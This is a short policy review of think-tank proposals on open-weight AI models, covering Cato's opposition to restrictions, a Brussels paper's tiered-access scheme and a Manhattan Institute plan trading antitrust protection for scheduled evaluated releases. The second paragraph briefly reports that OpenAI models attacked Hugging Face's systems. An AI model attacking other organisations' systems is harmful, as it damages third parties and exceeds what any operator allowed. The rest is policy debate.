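The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks restrictions on open models are currently more dangerous than the models themselves. It argues that cybersecurity is a problem for all AI, so governments shouldn't favour closed models over open ones. It also says that users need open models for work that closed ones can't do affordably, and that a choice of models makes it harder for a government to control access to information.

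Cato's warning about government control seems fair given how abruptly American officials cut off access to two Anthropic models. But its comparison of open and closed models omits the main difference, that a developer can't patch or withdraw a downloaded copy of an open model. Cato also gets its main example wrong. It says Claude attacked Hugging Face's open-weight models, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face's systems.

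*Beyond the Binary*, published by the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, proposes tiers of access. Developers would release a model openly only if they had credible evidence that they could control its risks. Otherwise, they would limit who gets it. The paper argues that one rule for all open-weight models makes little sense, because the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face differed in size by a factor of about 400. It also warns against treating the absence of a catastrophe so far as evidence of safety.

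One objection is that nobody can prove a model safe against every future modification. Requiring strong proof would in effect ban the most capable open models, but the tiers would change little if regulators accepted weak proof. Tiers also require agreement on who judges the models because, as the paper notes, one company can freely publish a model that another considers too dangerous. A national regulator could settle this for companies in its own country, but it would need agreements with other governments to cover companies elsewhere.

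The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes giving laboratories the antitrust protection they want so that they can cooperate against security threats and distillation. In return, they would have to release capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, after each had passed an independent risk evaluation. This would bring independent testing to American open releases without a general licensing law. However, a fixed schedule would pressure evaluators to approve each model on time, and a laboratory that didn't want the antitrust protection could ignore the arrangement.
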